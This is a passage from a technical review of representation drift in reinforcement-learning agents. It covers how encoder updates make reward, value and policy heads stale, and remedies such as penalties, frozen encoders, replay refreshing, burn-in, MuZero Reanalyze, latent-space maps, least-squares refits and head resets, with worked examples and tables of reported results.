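| Corners | Success rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | Success rate | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| CollectHealth | Success rate | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
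| QuarterCheetah | Return | 2,628 | 2,353 | 2,510 | 2,343 |

The effect was large only in TunnelVision, a grid with randomly placed obstacles, where the runs without the penalty varied widely. The student stayed close to the teacher in every task, so the penalty mainly helped the teacher to learn. This is direct evidence that encoder changes can disrupt a policy that is still training, and that limiting how much they alter the policy's outputs can help. It also shows that some tasks hardly need this protection. RAIL has no world model and only one policy to protect, so the benefit could differ for an agent with several heads.

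The cosine needs replacing before the penalty can protect a reward or value head. It compares directions and ignores size. Two policy outputs of (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1, even though the probability of the first action rises from 73% to 95% if the outputs are logits, the scores that determine action probabilities. For a head with a single number as its output, the cosine is 1 whenever both numbers have the same sign. A squared difference avoids this problem:

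λ · mean[(h(φ(x)) − h(φ̄(x)))²],

where φ̄ is the saved encoder, φ the changing one and h the fixed head. CHAIN's penalty has a similar form, but it compares successive versions of the whole network, so it also restrains changes in the head. The version here restrains only the encoder and costs one additional pass through the saved copy.

Such a penalty protects only the observations in its batches. In the rotation example, the penalty on a batch of states like A would be very small after a turn of 30 degrees, despite the large error for B. In the example with the charger beside the goal, even a turn of 90 degrees adds no penalty.

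It also matters which saved encoder the penalty uses for comparison. RAIL replaces the saved encoder in every round, which suits a policy that trains between rounds, because the policy can adapt to the changes the penalty allowed. A frozen head cannot adapt, and small changes add up over the rounds. Protecting it would require always comparing the new encoder with the one the head was trained on. The penalty would then also preserve any mistakes the head already made with that encoder.

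*VIGOR* also has a loss against what it calls encoder drift. That loss compares one encoder's outputs for two images, so it does not measure representation drift, which is the change in a single image's encoding when the encoder changes. Without this loss, *VIGOR* kept 93% of its full score on two simulated control tasks and 88% on two robot manipulation tasks, when tested with visual changes it had not met in training. Without a related loss on the dynamics model's predictions, it kept 89% and 46%, respectively. These figures are good evidence about robustness to new backgrounds and lighting, but little evidence about whether an old head would work with a newer encoder.

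### Encoders that stay fixed

An encoder that never changes cannot make a head stale. Some agents fix only some of the encoder's layers, and the learnable ones can still drift. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) introduces RISE, which combines learnable and fixed encoder layers so that agents can use recurrent networks on images with little extra computation. Adding RISE to leading non-recurrent agents raised their aggregate Atari score by 35.6%. That gain includes the benefit of memory, so it doesn't measure how fixing layers affects the heads.

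A discrete encoder offers another partial solution. It represents each image patch by the code of the most similar pattern in a stored codebook. If training can add patterns but never change existing ones, each code always refers to the same pattern. A new pattern can still take over some image patches that used to match an older one, so the heads would have to learn the new code. Further training of a recurrent network or transformer that turns the codes into the latent state can also cause drift.

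DINO-WM keeps its entire image encoder fixed. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, describe it as a frozen DINOv2 encoder, pretrained on images, with a transformer that learns to predict the features of the next image. They compared it with LeWorldModel and PLDM, two world models that learn their encoder and dynamics together. All the models learned from recorded data and planned in the same way. On Push-T, in which the agent pushes a block into position, DINO-WM succeeded in 92% of trials, LeWorldModel in 94% and PLDM in 78%. On a cube task, the rates were 86%, 72% and 62%, respectively.

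TD-MPC2 reached only 12% and 4% in this comparison. Maes and colleagues suspect that its planner chose actions unlike those in the recorded data and that its model predicted the results of the chosen actions badly, so the low scores are not an argument against letting its encoder change.

DINO-WM shows that fixed, general-purpose features can be enough for planning. Its results are less informative about reward and value heads, because it plans by comparing predicted features with those of a goal image. An agent that added a reward head to such an encoder would still have to train the head, and the features might not contain the information needed to predict the reward.

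Even with a fixed encoder, a head stays valid only for the kinds of images it was trained on. In another Push-T test, Maes and colleagues changed the scene's appearance without retraining the models. The table gives the percentage of successful plans.

| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
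| Colour of the canvas | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Size of the agent | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |

DINO-WM's performance fell only slightly when the agent changed colour, but it failed almost completely when the agent changed size. Its initial success rate was also much lower in this test, so the table does not show that frozen features are more robust in general. If the delivery robot moves to a building with different carpets, freezing its encoder rules out drift as the cause of any new errors, but the heads may still receive latent states that were absent from their training data.

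RAIL provides more favourable evidence for reusing encoders. After training on one task, Mammadov and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a new policy on a second task in the same environment. In one case, the second task rewarded a different class of object. The new policies did about as well as those from a complete run of RAIL on the second task. RAIL's encoders are trained to tell states apart, and the policy's gradients do not reach them, which may be why they retained features that the first task did not reward. The result covers only changes of task within a familiar environment.

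### What frozen features can leave out

The main objection to freezing the encoder is that nobody knows in advance which features the heads will need. Suppose the robot's encoder finished training before the office began to mark urgent parcels with a small red sticker. If it maps parcels with and without the sticker to the same latent state, no reward head can learn that urgent parcels earn more reward. Training the encoder further could add the missing feature, but freezing rules that out.

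In ablations on five Atari games, JEDI also performed best as the full agent, whose encoder learns from the diffusion and reward losses. Blocking the gradients of the diffusion loss lowered the score. The worst variant took its latent states from a separately trained variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Reconstruction alone evidently produced less useful features than learning to predict.

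JEDI also did better overall than Horizon Imagination, an agent with separately learned latent states, when Lim and colleagues compared them on four Atari games and four tasks in a Minecraft-like world. Horizon Imagination trained faster, taking 27 hours against JEDI's 38 on the same type of processor. The agents differ in many other ways, including sevenfold in number of parameters, so this comparison provides less evidence than the ablation about the effect of the features' source.

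End-to-end training was best in JEDI and harmful in TD7, but the term refers to different losses in the two papers. In TD7 it meant letting the value loss change the encoder, whereas in JEDI it means training the encoder through predictions of the next latent state, the reward and the end of the episode. TD7's encoder also learns from predictions about the environment throughout training. Both results are compatible with the view that an encoder should keep learning from what the environment does, but not necessarily from value estimates that keep changing. Dreamer's ablation fits this view too, since Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients.

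Stooke and colleagues found that encoders trained without rewards worked well on control tasks but not in every Atari game, so the evidence from image-based agents is mixed. It is therefore reasonable to run the refitting test before freezing the encoder, including rewards from any new task. If the new heads fail where heads on a retrained encoder succeed, the frozen features lack information the heads need. If the new heads succeed, freezing is safe for the situations tested.

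### Heads that keep learning and heads that cannot

The right measure depends first on whether the head is still being trained. A head still in training can recover from drift, so the aim is to give it enough time. In MuZero and TD-MPC2, the easiest change is to lower the encoder's learning rate, because their reward and value losses shape the encoder and can continue to do so. Training the encoder in bursts would interfere more with these agents, because the heads' losses cannot change the encoder while it is paused. If the heads are not updated during a burst, the encoder would also be learning from fixed heads. Bursts suit Dreamer better because it already uses detached states to train its actor and compute its main critic loss, provided that the replay critic loss is also detached while the world model is paused.

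Another option is to raise the head's learning rate or give the head more updates per encoder update. Like slowing the encoder, this reduces how fast the encoder changes relative to how fast the head learns, but it doesn't delay new features. A higher learning rate adds gradient noise, and more updates require more computation.

For a frozen head, most of these measures only postpone the failure. In the rotation example, the old head ranks B above A once the features have turned by about 53 degrees. This takes about 530 updates at 0.1 degrees per update, and about 1,770 at 0.3 times that speed. With bursts of 250 updates, the third burst brings the turn to 75 degrees and reverses the ranking at once. A reward head that can no longer learn, for example because the robot has stopped receiving rewards, must keep the encoder version it was trained on, along with the matching dynamics model if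 it scores imagined states. If the encoder has to change, a penalty can keep the head's outputs close to those of the original encoder and head, but only on the observations included in the penalty.

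## Refreshing latent states, values and policies stored in replay

Even when an encoder changes slowly, latent states saved long ago gradually stop matching the ones it would now produce. Replay buffers often store latent states and other computed quantities alongside the raw experience, and an encoder update affects these quantities in different ways.

| Stored item | Effect of an encoder update | Other reasons it goes out of date |
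|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | None | None |
| Rewards | None | The task changes |
| Latent and recurrent states | Current heads may misread them | None |
| Values from a value head or search | None | The policy changes, or later estimates are better |
| Action probabilities from a search | None | A later search would find better actions |

Any value head can use a stored value, such as 8.1 for the fork, as a target, even though it may become a poor estimate, whereas a stored latent state is usable only by heads fitted to the encoder that produced it. In the rotation example, a head refitted after a 30-degree turn outputs the correct 0.90 and 0.10 for newly encoded states A and B, but 0.68 and −0.31 for their latent states stored before the turn.

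Training longer on a mixture of old and new latent states doesn't solve this. If a 90-degree rotation of the latent space changes the correct weights from (1, 0) to (0, −1), no single linear head fits both the old and new states. MuZero and TD-MPC2 avoid the problem by storing observations and encoding them again for every batch. This is harder for a recurrent agent, because its latent state also depends on earlier steps in the episode.

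### Stale recurrent states and burn-in

R2D2, one of the agents in the churn experiments, drew attention to stale recurrent states in 2019. To measure their effect, Kapturowski and colleagues ran the current network on the same observations with two different memory vectors, the one that training would use (h) and a freshly computed one (ĥ). They then compared the resulting action values q:

ΔQ = ‖q(h) − q(ĥ)‖ / max|q(ĥ)|

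Suppose the fresh values at the robot's fork are 8.1 and 6.6 and the stale ones are 7.3 and 6.9. The discrepancy is 0.85/8.1, or about 0.11, but the robot would still choose the right corridor.

"Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning" compares several ways to start a replayed sequence. The simplest sets the network's memory to zero, while another starts from the memory vector saved when the agent collected the data. A third, burn-in, runs the network over some earlier observations to produce a starting memory, then trains only on the steps that follow. Zero starts caused the largest discrepancies in Q-values, especially early in the sequence. Burn-in reduced these early errors, but stored states worked better overall. Combining the two gave the smallest discrepancies at the end of the sequence and the most reliable gains in score.

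The combination helps because burn-in reduces the error in a stale stored state, and the stored state may preserve information from before the burn-in. If a network retains 95% of an error in its memory at each step, a burn-in of 40 steps removes 87% of the error. If it retains 99%, the same burn-in removes only about a third. Burn-in from a zero state cannot recover the earlier information. If the delivery robot received the instruction "desk 12" 100 steps ago, the last 40 camera images do not contain it. A stored memory vector may contain it, but in features that the current network could misread.

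Burn-in also requires computation. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* gives R2D2's settings as 64 sequences per batch, each with 40 steps of burn-in and 80 steps of training. Both the current and the target network encode every image, so each batch requires 15,360 encoder passes, a third of them for burn-in.

Stale memory can be harmful even when the data are only a few updates old. The blog post *Stale hidden states in PPO-LSTM* describes this problem in PPO, which collects a batch of experience, makes several small updates on it and then discards it. PPO limits these updates by comparing the current policy with the one that collected the data. If the current policy runs on stale memory, it can appear closer to the old policy than it is, and PPO then allows too large a change.

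The post's remedy is to recompute the stored memory every few small updates. This greatly improved the return in a task where the agent had to remember several goals. In a cluttered grid where memory hardly mattered, refreshing left the return about the same, even though the policy changed much more per batch without it. These results suggest that refreshing matters most in tasks that depend on memory, though three runs per setting is limited evidence.

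### How Dreamer starts replayed sequences

According to the methods section of the 2025 paper by Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer saves its latent states while it collects data and starts each replayed sequence from a saved state. The world model then computes new latent states for the sequence with its current parameters, and the agent writes them back into the buffer. Hafner and colleagues list this among the changes from earlier versions of Dreamer.

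The age of a saved state therefore depends on how often training samples it. A batch of 16 sequences of 64 steps covers 1,024 steps. In a buffer of one million steps with uniform sampling, the agent refreshes each state about once every 980 updates, and about 5% of the states are more than 2,900 updates old. With Dreamer's capacity of five million steps, the average interval is about 4,900 updates. Making more updates per environment step doesn't change these figures, because the encoder then changes more often too. Dreamer also fills each batch with new sequences first, and their saved states are nearly current.

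Only the starting state comes from an older network, but its error can carry into later states. If the memory keeps 95% of that error at each step, about 60% remains after ten steps and 4% at the end of the sequence. The agent writes these partly refreshed states back into the buffer, and a later sequence may start from one of them. Hafner and colleagues describe no burn-in, so Dreamer appears to train on the early steps too, and to start some imagined rollouts from them.

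Their ablations cover robustness techniques and learning signals but not the start states, so how much refreshing contributes is unknown. One can estimate the remaining error by running the current network on a sample of episodes from their first step, then comparing the heads' outputs on the resulting states with their outputs on states computed from saved start states. This is the same kind of measure as R2D2's discrepancy.

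Saving latent states instead of images doesn't reduce storage in Dreamer. The default model's memory vector has 8,192 numbers, as Hafner and colleagues specify in the earlier preprint. At four bytes per number, it takes up 33 kilobytes, while a 64 by 64 pixel colour image takes up 12 kilobytes.

### MuZero Reanalyze step by step

MuZero saves the action probabilities and the value that its search produced at each step. On Atari, the buffer holds 125,000 sequences of 200 steps, or 25 million steps in total, so it can contain search results from very different stages of training. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant for smaller amounts of data, runs new searches on the old observations. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe the procedure, which on Atari works as follows:

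1. Choose a random step in a stored episode, and encode the observations up to that step with the current encoder.
2. Search from the resulting latent state with the current dynamics function and heads. Each search runs 50 simulations, which extend imagined action sequences and revise the estimated values of the actions.
3. Use the share of simulations that tried each action first as the new policy target.
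4. Repeat the encoding and search for each of the next five recorded steps.
5. Compute the value targets from the recorded rewards over several steps and a value from a target network with recent parameters.
6. Return to the first latent state, predict rewards, values and action probabilities over the same five steps with the dynamics function, and train the network towards the targets.

MuZero Reanalyze recomputes the policy and value targets for stored trajectories with more recent network parameters, leaving the observations, actions and rewards unchanged. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this reuse of stored data one of the main mechanisms behind the data efficiency of MuZero-style agents. In the original version of Reanalyze, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a recomputed policy target in 80% of updates.

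The encoder and heads match in each new search, as they do in MuZero's ordinary search. The new policy target also doesn't depend on the action the older policy took in that state.

With 200 million frames per Atari game, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median of 731% of human performance, compared with 431% for the best earlier model-free agent. That gap reflects all the differences between the two agents, not only refreshing. The 2021 experiments varied the share of targets that came from stored data, while keeping the number of searches and updates constant. The median was 1,332% with two billion frames, 1,006% with 200 million and 127% with 20 million. The first tenfold cut in data therefore lowered the median by about a quarter, and the second lowered it by almost nine tenths. Refreshing makes old data more useful, but it cannot keep making up for less and less new experience.

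An ablation on recorded data from 46 Atari games better isolates the effect of the policy target. All versions learned values the same way and chose actions by search. The median score was 170% when the policy head learned to imitate the recorded actions and 265% when it learned from fresh searches. But the recordings came from a DQN agent, so the comparison shows the advantage of searching over imitating a weaker agent. It doesn't measure how much less useful a stored search result becomes as it ages.

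### Old actions in value targets

If a value target includes several recorded rewards, recomputing it with a new network does not fully update it, because those rewards followed from the old policy's actions. Suppose the robot once entered the short corridor, stopped for two steps and then delivered its parcel on the fifth step. At a discount of 0.9, the five-step target for the fork is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, even if the current policy would never stop there. A one-step target uses the current value of the corridor and gives the correct value, 8.1.

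EfficientZero, a later agent based on MuZero, adjusts for this. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, use fewer recorded rewards for older data and add a value from a new search with the current model. The target is

zₜ = uₜ + γuₜ₊₁ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₜ₊ₗ₋₁ + γˡνₜ₊ₗ,

where u is a recorded reward, ν the new search value and l the number of recorded rewards, which shrinks as the data age. The correction reduces the influence of outdated actions but makes the target depend more on the current value head. If drift has made that head inaccurate, a shorter horizon brings more of its error into the target. In the robot example, a value of 4 instead of 9 for the corridor would lower the one-step target to 3.6, while the five-step target would still be 6.6.

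Schrittwieser and colleagues found that using real rewards seemed to help more than the outdated actions hurt, and they kept a fixed horizon of five steps on Atari. They suspect that bootstrapping too early causes the larger bias. The strong results of EfficientZero do not settle the question, because EfficientZero also differs from MuZero in other ways. For an agent with a drifting encoder, it is reasonable to compare both targets with the current policy's returns on a few new episodes.

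Refreshing many targets takes a lot of computation. If each of the 1,024 sequences in a MuZero batch needs six searches with 50 simulations, a full refresh takes about 307,000 simulations per update. *ReZero* (2024) reanalyses the entire buffer periodically instead of refreshing each batch. It works backwards through each episode, so the result from one step can replace part of the search at the step before. With a full pass every 10,000 updates, for example, no target would get much more than 10,000 updates old.

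### When refreshing spreads an error

Running the search again helps only if the current network is better than the one that produced the old result. If the reward head predicts reward for releasing a parcel, as in the gripper example, a new search from an old corridor image may recommend dropping the parcel. If the agent stores this result as the new policy target, the policy head learns the mistake from old experience as well as new. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the recorded rewards can't correct such a mistake if the action never appears in the data.

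The simplest protection is to keep the original search results and, before a large refresh, compare them with new ones on a sample. A better search should sometimes change the preferred action, so disagreement alone is not an error. But if the new search rejects actions that led to high recorded returns, it is worth checking the reward and value heads before replacing the old targets.

### How old the average latent state is

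For a buffer of N steps, an agent that re-encodes R steps per second in a fixed order completes a pass every N/R seconds. The average stored latent state is then

N/(2R)

seconds old. The table assumes one million stored steps, ten encoder updates per second and one encoder pass per step. Without refreshing, the age depends on how fast new data replace old data, here at 100 steps per second.

| Re-encodings per second | Time for a full pass | Average age | Average age in updates |
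|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5,000 seconds | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 seconds | 500 seconds | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 50 seconds | 500 |
| 50,000 | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 |

If the encoder turns by 0.1 degrees per update, the average stored latent state is 10 degrees behind even in the last row. A current head would then output −0.04 for state B instead of 0.10. Choosing steps to refresh at random instead of in order doubles the average age, because some steps wait much longer than others.

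Encoding each batch when the agent needs it usually takes less compute than refreshing the buffer. With 1,024 steps per batch and ten updates per second, this takes 10,240 encoder passes per second, and the latent states are always current. If the same number of passes were used to refresh the buffer, the average latent state would be about 490 updates old. Refreshing in the background can be the better choice when every sampled step needs a long history, or when the encoder changes so slowly that old latent states are still accurate.

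RISE, the agent with learnable and fixed encoder layers, updates 256 values per batch, and each one depends on 160 past images. Encoding all those images with the current and target networks would take about 82,000 passes. RISE instead stores features from a frozen, pretrained image network and needs only 512 passes through its learnable encoder. At 512 numbers per step, the stored features take up 2 gigabytes per million steps.

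*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* also tested stored features from the agent's own changing encoder. These stale features performed only slightly worse on five Atari games. Features from an averaged encoder, which changes more slowly, also hurt performance, so slowing the drift did not solve the problem. RISE processes the current image with its current encoder and uses the stored features only for its memory, so an agent whose value head depended entirely on stale features could do much worse.

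### What to keep in the buffer

For most agents, the safest choice is to store raw observations and encode them again for each batch. One million colour images of 64 by 64 pixels take up about 12 gigabytes without compression. Encoding the observations again lets the reward and value losses train the encoder, as MuZero and TD-MPC2 require. A stored latent state is a constant, so a loss computed from it can't change the encoder that produced it.

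Recurrent agents can save latent states as starting points and refresh them during training. They still need to keep the raw observations so that a new encoder can process them. It also helps to save the update number at which each latent state was computed, so that the agent can use a longer burn-in for older states, or return to the start of the episode if a state is too old.

Storing only latent states from a frozen encoder uses the fewest resources for long histories, but the agent can't later extract anything else from its past experience. For example, if the stored features omit the red sticker on urgent parcels, a better encoder can detect the sticker on new deliveries but can't recover it from the stored features of old ones.

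## Reconnecting heads after a large retraining of the encoder

Sometimes the encoder changes all at once, for example when the office gives the delivery robot a new camera or retrains its encoder to detect the red stickers on urgent parcels. The old heads then receive latent states from what is effectively a different network, and a more gradual schedule or an averaged copy doesn't help. Whether to keep, refit or replace the heads depends mainly on the available data.

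### Four procedures and the data they need

One can hold the new encoder to the old latent space by adding a penalty to its training loss:

λ · mean‖φ_new(x) − φ_old(x)‖².

Here φ_old is a saved copy of the old encoder, and x is an observation that both encoders can process. Unlike a penalty on one head's output, this penalty protects all the heads, but it also prevents harmless rearrangements of the features. To represent the red sticker, we can add a few dimensions to the latent state that are excluded from the penalty and from the old heads' inputs.

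Learning a map from the new latent states to the old ones leaves the new encoder unrestricted. A common choice is an affine map, a matrix R plus a constant shift c, chosen to minimize

mean‖Rφ_new(x) + c − φ_old(x)‖².

The old head then receives Rz + c instead of z. Fitting an unrestricted affine map for a latent state of 512 numbers requires at least 513 observations, which can be unlabeled. A model-based agent can apply the map once, to the state where planning starts, and run the old dynamics model and heads from there. The old heads still can't respond to the sticker, because the old latent space has no feature for it.

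Refitting trains the old head on labelled observations that the new encoder has processed. The reward head uses recorded rewards as labels. A value head needs either returns from the current policy or bootstrapped targets. A policy head can learn to reproduce the old policy's action probabilities if the old encoder is still available. The old encoder and reward head can supply reward labels in the same way, though the refitted head then copies their mistakes.

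Training a new head from scratch also requires labels but discards the old weights. This suits a new task whose rewards the old head would predict wrongly with any encoder. In Dreamer, the reward head should be trained first because its errors affect the critic and then the actor.

| Procedure | Data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the new encoder to the old latent space | Observations that both encoders can process | The encoder has less freedom to learn |
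| Map new latent states to old ones | Observations that both encoders can process | Old heads cannot use new features |
| Refit the head | Labelled observations, encoded again | Labels may leave some weights undetermined |
| Start the head afresh | Labelled observations, usually more of them | The head's outputs are useless at first |

If the robot keeps its camera, the replay buffer already holds suitable data for all four procedures. If it switches to a new kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, the new encoder can't process the old images, so the rewards recorded with them can't be used for refitting. The robot would then have to carry both sensors for a while. Each moment that both sensors record provides a pair for the map, and the old encoder and head can label that moment.

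### A least-squares refit with two labelled states

Suppose the retrained encoder encodes nearness to the goal, g, and battery charge, b, as the latent state z = (g + b, g − b). The reward still equals g, so the correct weights for the reward head are (0.5, 0.5). The old reward head, with weights (1, 0), now outputs 1.1 for state A and 0.9 for state B, instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

A least-squares refit chooses the weights w that minimize the sum of squared errors on the labelled states. They satisfy

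(Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ) w = Σ rᵢzᵢ.

The latent states are now (1.1, 0.7) for A and (0.9, −0.7) for B. With both rewards known, the equations are

2.02w₁ + 0.14w₂ = 1.08

0.14w₁ + 0.98w₂ = 0.56

and their only solution is (0.5, 0.5).

If only A has a label, both equations reduce to 1.1w₁ + 0.7w₂ = 0.9, which has infinitely many solutions. The label determines the component of the weight vector along A's latent state but not the component perpendicular to it. All the solutions give the correct reward for A, but they give different rewards for B.

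| Rule for choosing among the solutions | Weights | Output for A | Output for B (correct: 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | (0.58, 0.37) | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Closest to the old weights | (0.87, −0.08) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Closest to the old weights after mapping | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Staying close to the old weights gives the worst result because those weights were fitted to features that no longer exist. The method in the last row first translates the old weights, using a map from the new latent states to the old ones. Here the map requires only three unlabelled observations, and it can determine weights that a few labels leave undetermined.

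Additional labels don't help if their feature vectors all point in the same direction. With the charger beside the goal, g equals b in every logged state, so the second feature is always 0. A thousand recorded rewards then determine that w₁ = 0.5 but don't constrain w₂. If w₂ = 0, the head outputs 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

A direction with very little variation is almost as bad. If the second feature varies around 0 with a standard deviation s, independently of the first, and the rewards have noise σ, the standard error of w₂ after n labels is about

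σ/(s√n).

With σ = 0.05, s = 0.01 and 100 labels, the standard error is 0.5, as large as the weight. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 10,000 labels. Before the refit, near-zero singular values of the matrix of labelled latent states identify directions about which the labels contain almost no information.

### Adapting the encoder under a fixed policy head

An encoder can sometimes adapt to new surroundings without rewards while the policy head stays fixed. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a method called PAD. During ordinary training, the encoder learns from the policy's loss and from a second task that needs no labels. For control tasks, the second task is to predict the action that led from one observation to the next (inverse dynamics). After deployment, PAD uses only the second loss and updates the encoder with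 one gradient step at each time step. It has no penalty that keeps the encoder close to the old latent space.

PAD improved results in 31 of 36 altered environments. It raised a simulated walker's return from 406 to 468 when the colours changed. A real robot arm that had trained in simulation pushed a cube to its target in 88% of trials on a patterned tablecloth, compared with 64% without adaptation. Adaptation still helped in six of seven tasks when episodes were ten times the normal length. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the fixed head keeps working because the encoder continues to train on a loss already used during joint training.

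In the maze experiments by Hansen and colleagues, the agent chose among a few discrete movements, and adaptation by inverse dynamics lowered the return in all four altered mazes. It also lowered the return in the original maze, from 585 to −416. A random agent scored −868. The original maze and the policy head were both unchanged, so the encoder updates must have caused the fall. This is among the most direct demonstrations of a stale head in the literature, though Hansen and colleagues did not describe it in those terms.

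Another label-free task worked much better in the mazes. The encoder learned to recognize whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and adaptation then raised the return in all four altered mazes. In the original maze, the return fell only from 729 to 681. On the control tasks, the rotation task helped in only four of nine cases. The choice of loss therefore matters, but Hansen and colleagues offer no automatic way to choose one. A cautious user would first run the adaptation in the original environment, where any large drop in return is a warning.

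They also tried retraining the encoder and the policy head together on rewards from the new environment. The table gives returns with randomized colours.

| Task | No adaptation | PAD, no rewards | 1 episode with rewards | 10 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 406 | 468 | 395 | 489 | 561 |
| Walker, stand | 743 | 797 | 661 | 728 | 784 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 585 | 630 | 538 | 605 | 650 |

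Retraining on a single labelled episode made every agent perform worse than it did without retraining. One possible reason is that the data had too little variety, as in the least-squares example. With 100 episodes, retraining beat PAD on two of the three tasks.

### Joining separately trained encoders and policies

Connecting a fixed head to the encoder of another agent, trained separately on the same task, is a severe test. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) combined encoders and controllers from different agents that had learned a car-racing game from images. Their controller is everything after the image layers, so it resembles a multi-layer policy head. Complete agents scored about 830 on the green track. Connecting one agent's encoder to the controller of an agent that differed only in its random seed gave a score of 175.

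Their remedy is to describe each observation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference observations, called anchors. The controller receives the cosines of the angles between the latent state x and the latent states of the anchors:

(cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_d)).

If an encoder update rotates x and all the anchors together, these numbers stay the same, so the rotation doesn't affect this head, though it would ruin an ordinary one. Other changes still affect it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the anchors shift at every gradient step, which can make training less stable.

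Ricciardi and colleagues therefore average the anchors' latent states over time, with a coefficient of 0.999. Their printed formula gives that weight to the newest values, which would hardly slow the anchors, so the two weights may be swapped. If the average does move slowly, the anchors lag behind the encoder and a rotation is no longer entirely harmless.

R3L can't reconnect an existing head because the controller has to learn from relative representations from the start. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) present SAPS, a later method that can reconnect an existing head by fitting an affine map between two trained encoders. They obtain pairs of observations by either recolouring the images or replaying the same actions in both versions of a deterministic game.

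In the table, "complete agent" means one that trained as a whole for the conditions in that row.

| Encoder and controller | Complete agent | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, both green, different seeds | 829 | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Racing, both red, different seeds | 854 | 43 | 776 | 807 |
| Racing, distant camera with green controller | 872 | 152 | 527 | 714 |
| Racing, green encoder with slow-driving controller | 996 | 148 | 268 | 764 |
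| Lunar lander, both white, different seeds | 221 | −413 | No result | 19 |

On the racing track, a linear mapping was nearly enough to make another agent's encoder usable, even without further training of the controller. The landing task shows that high similarity scores do not guarantee good performance. After mapping, matching frames had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.92 to 0.99, yet the landers did far worse than agents whose encoder and controller were trained together. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a slight misalignment is enough to make a landing fail.

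A retrained encoder usually starts from its predecessor's weights, so mapping between their latent spaces should be easier than mapping between those of unrelated encoders, but neither study tested this. Nor did they test reward or value heads, where small mapping errors could accumulate during planning. After fitting a map, one should run the head-swap test through it on observations not used in the fit.

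### Refitting the last layer from replay

*Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Levine et al., 2017) applies least-squares refits to the Atari agent DQN. Every 500,000 steps, the method passes about a million stored transitions through the current network and solves for the weights of the network's last layer.

Without regularization, the refits performed poorly because the least-squares matrices were ill-conditioned, meaning that some directions had almost no variation. After training on Breakout, 96% of the features were zero. Levine and colleagues solved this by pulling the solution towards the existing weights:

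w = (A + λI)⁻¹(b + λw_old).

A and b are the averages of zᵢzᵢᵀ and yᵢzᵢ over the stored data, yᵢ is a bootstrapped target, and I is the identity matrix. A dominates where the data determine the weights well, and the weights stay near w_old elsewhere. Values of λ between 0.1 and 10 worked well across games. At one Breakout checkpoint, the unaltered network scored 292, a refit with λ = 1 scored 322, and a refit with λ = 0.000001 scored 14. Weak regularization was unreliable, since it did as well or better at several later checkpoints.

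Refits on new experience from the current policy did worse than refits on the replay buffer, which mixes data from many past policies. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the buffer's wider coverage of states.

In full training runs, the best version of the method raised DQN's peak score in all five games, for example from 1,976 to 3,361 in Space Invaders. With DoubleDQN, it raised the peak score in four games but lowered it in Q*bert, from 14,875 to 12,728. The scores for the unmodified agents came from an earlier publication, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

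These gains do not show that a refit can repair a head after a large change to the encoder. DQN's last layer had trained along with its features, so it was never far out of date, and the best refits changed its weights least. Tests of the method's separate components suggest that the benefit came mainly from fitting the layer to a large batch at once. After a large retraining, regularizing towards the old weights could do harm, as it did for state B in the least-squares example. It would be safer to translate the old weights with a map and regularize towards the result, or towards zero if there is no map.

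### Starting the last layers afresh

Discarding a head does less harm than one might expect, provided the stored experience is kept. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) periodically randomly reinitialized parts of three model-free agents while keeping the replay buffer. They did this to undo overfitting to early experience, not to repair stale heads.

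| Agent | Reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| DrQ, control from images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |
| SAC, control from measurements | Whole network | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. On a running task where resets brought no benefit, SAC's return dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the replay buffer as well greatly hurt performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that relearning to act is relatively easy when the data and features are intact. DrQ is the closest parallel to putting a new head on an existing encoder, because its first four layers kept their weights through each reset.

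A reset has to include any state derived from the old head. Nikishin and colleagues also reset the target networks, in agents that had them, and the optimizer's running averages for each weight. Otherwise, an old target network would keep supplying values from before the reset.

Another risk is training a new head with too many updates on too little data. When SAC made 100,000 updates on its first 100 transitions, it never recovered, even after collecting nearly a million more transitions. This experiment overtrained the whole agent, so a new head on a sound encoder may be less vulnerable. All these agents also continued to receive rewards. A robot that no longer receives rewards can rebuild its reward head only from old reward labels that the new encoder can still use.

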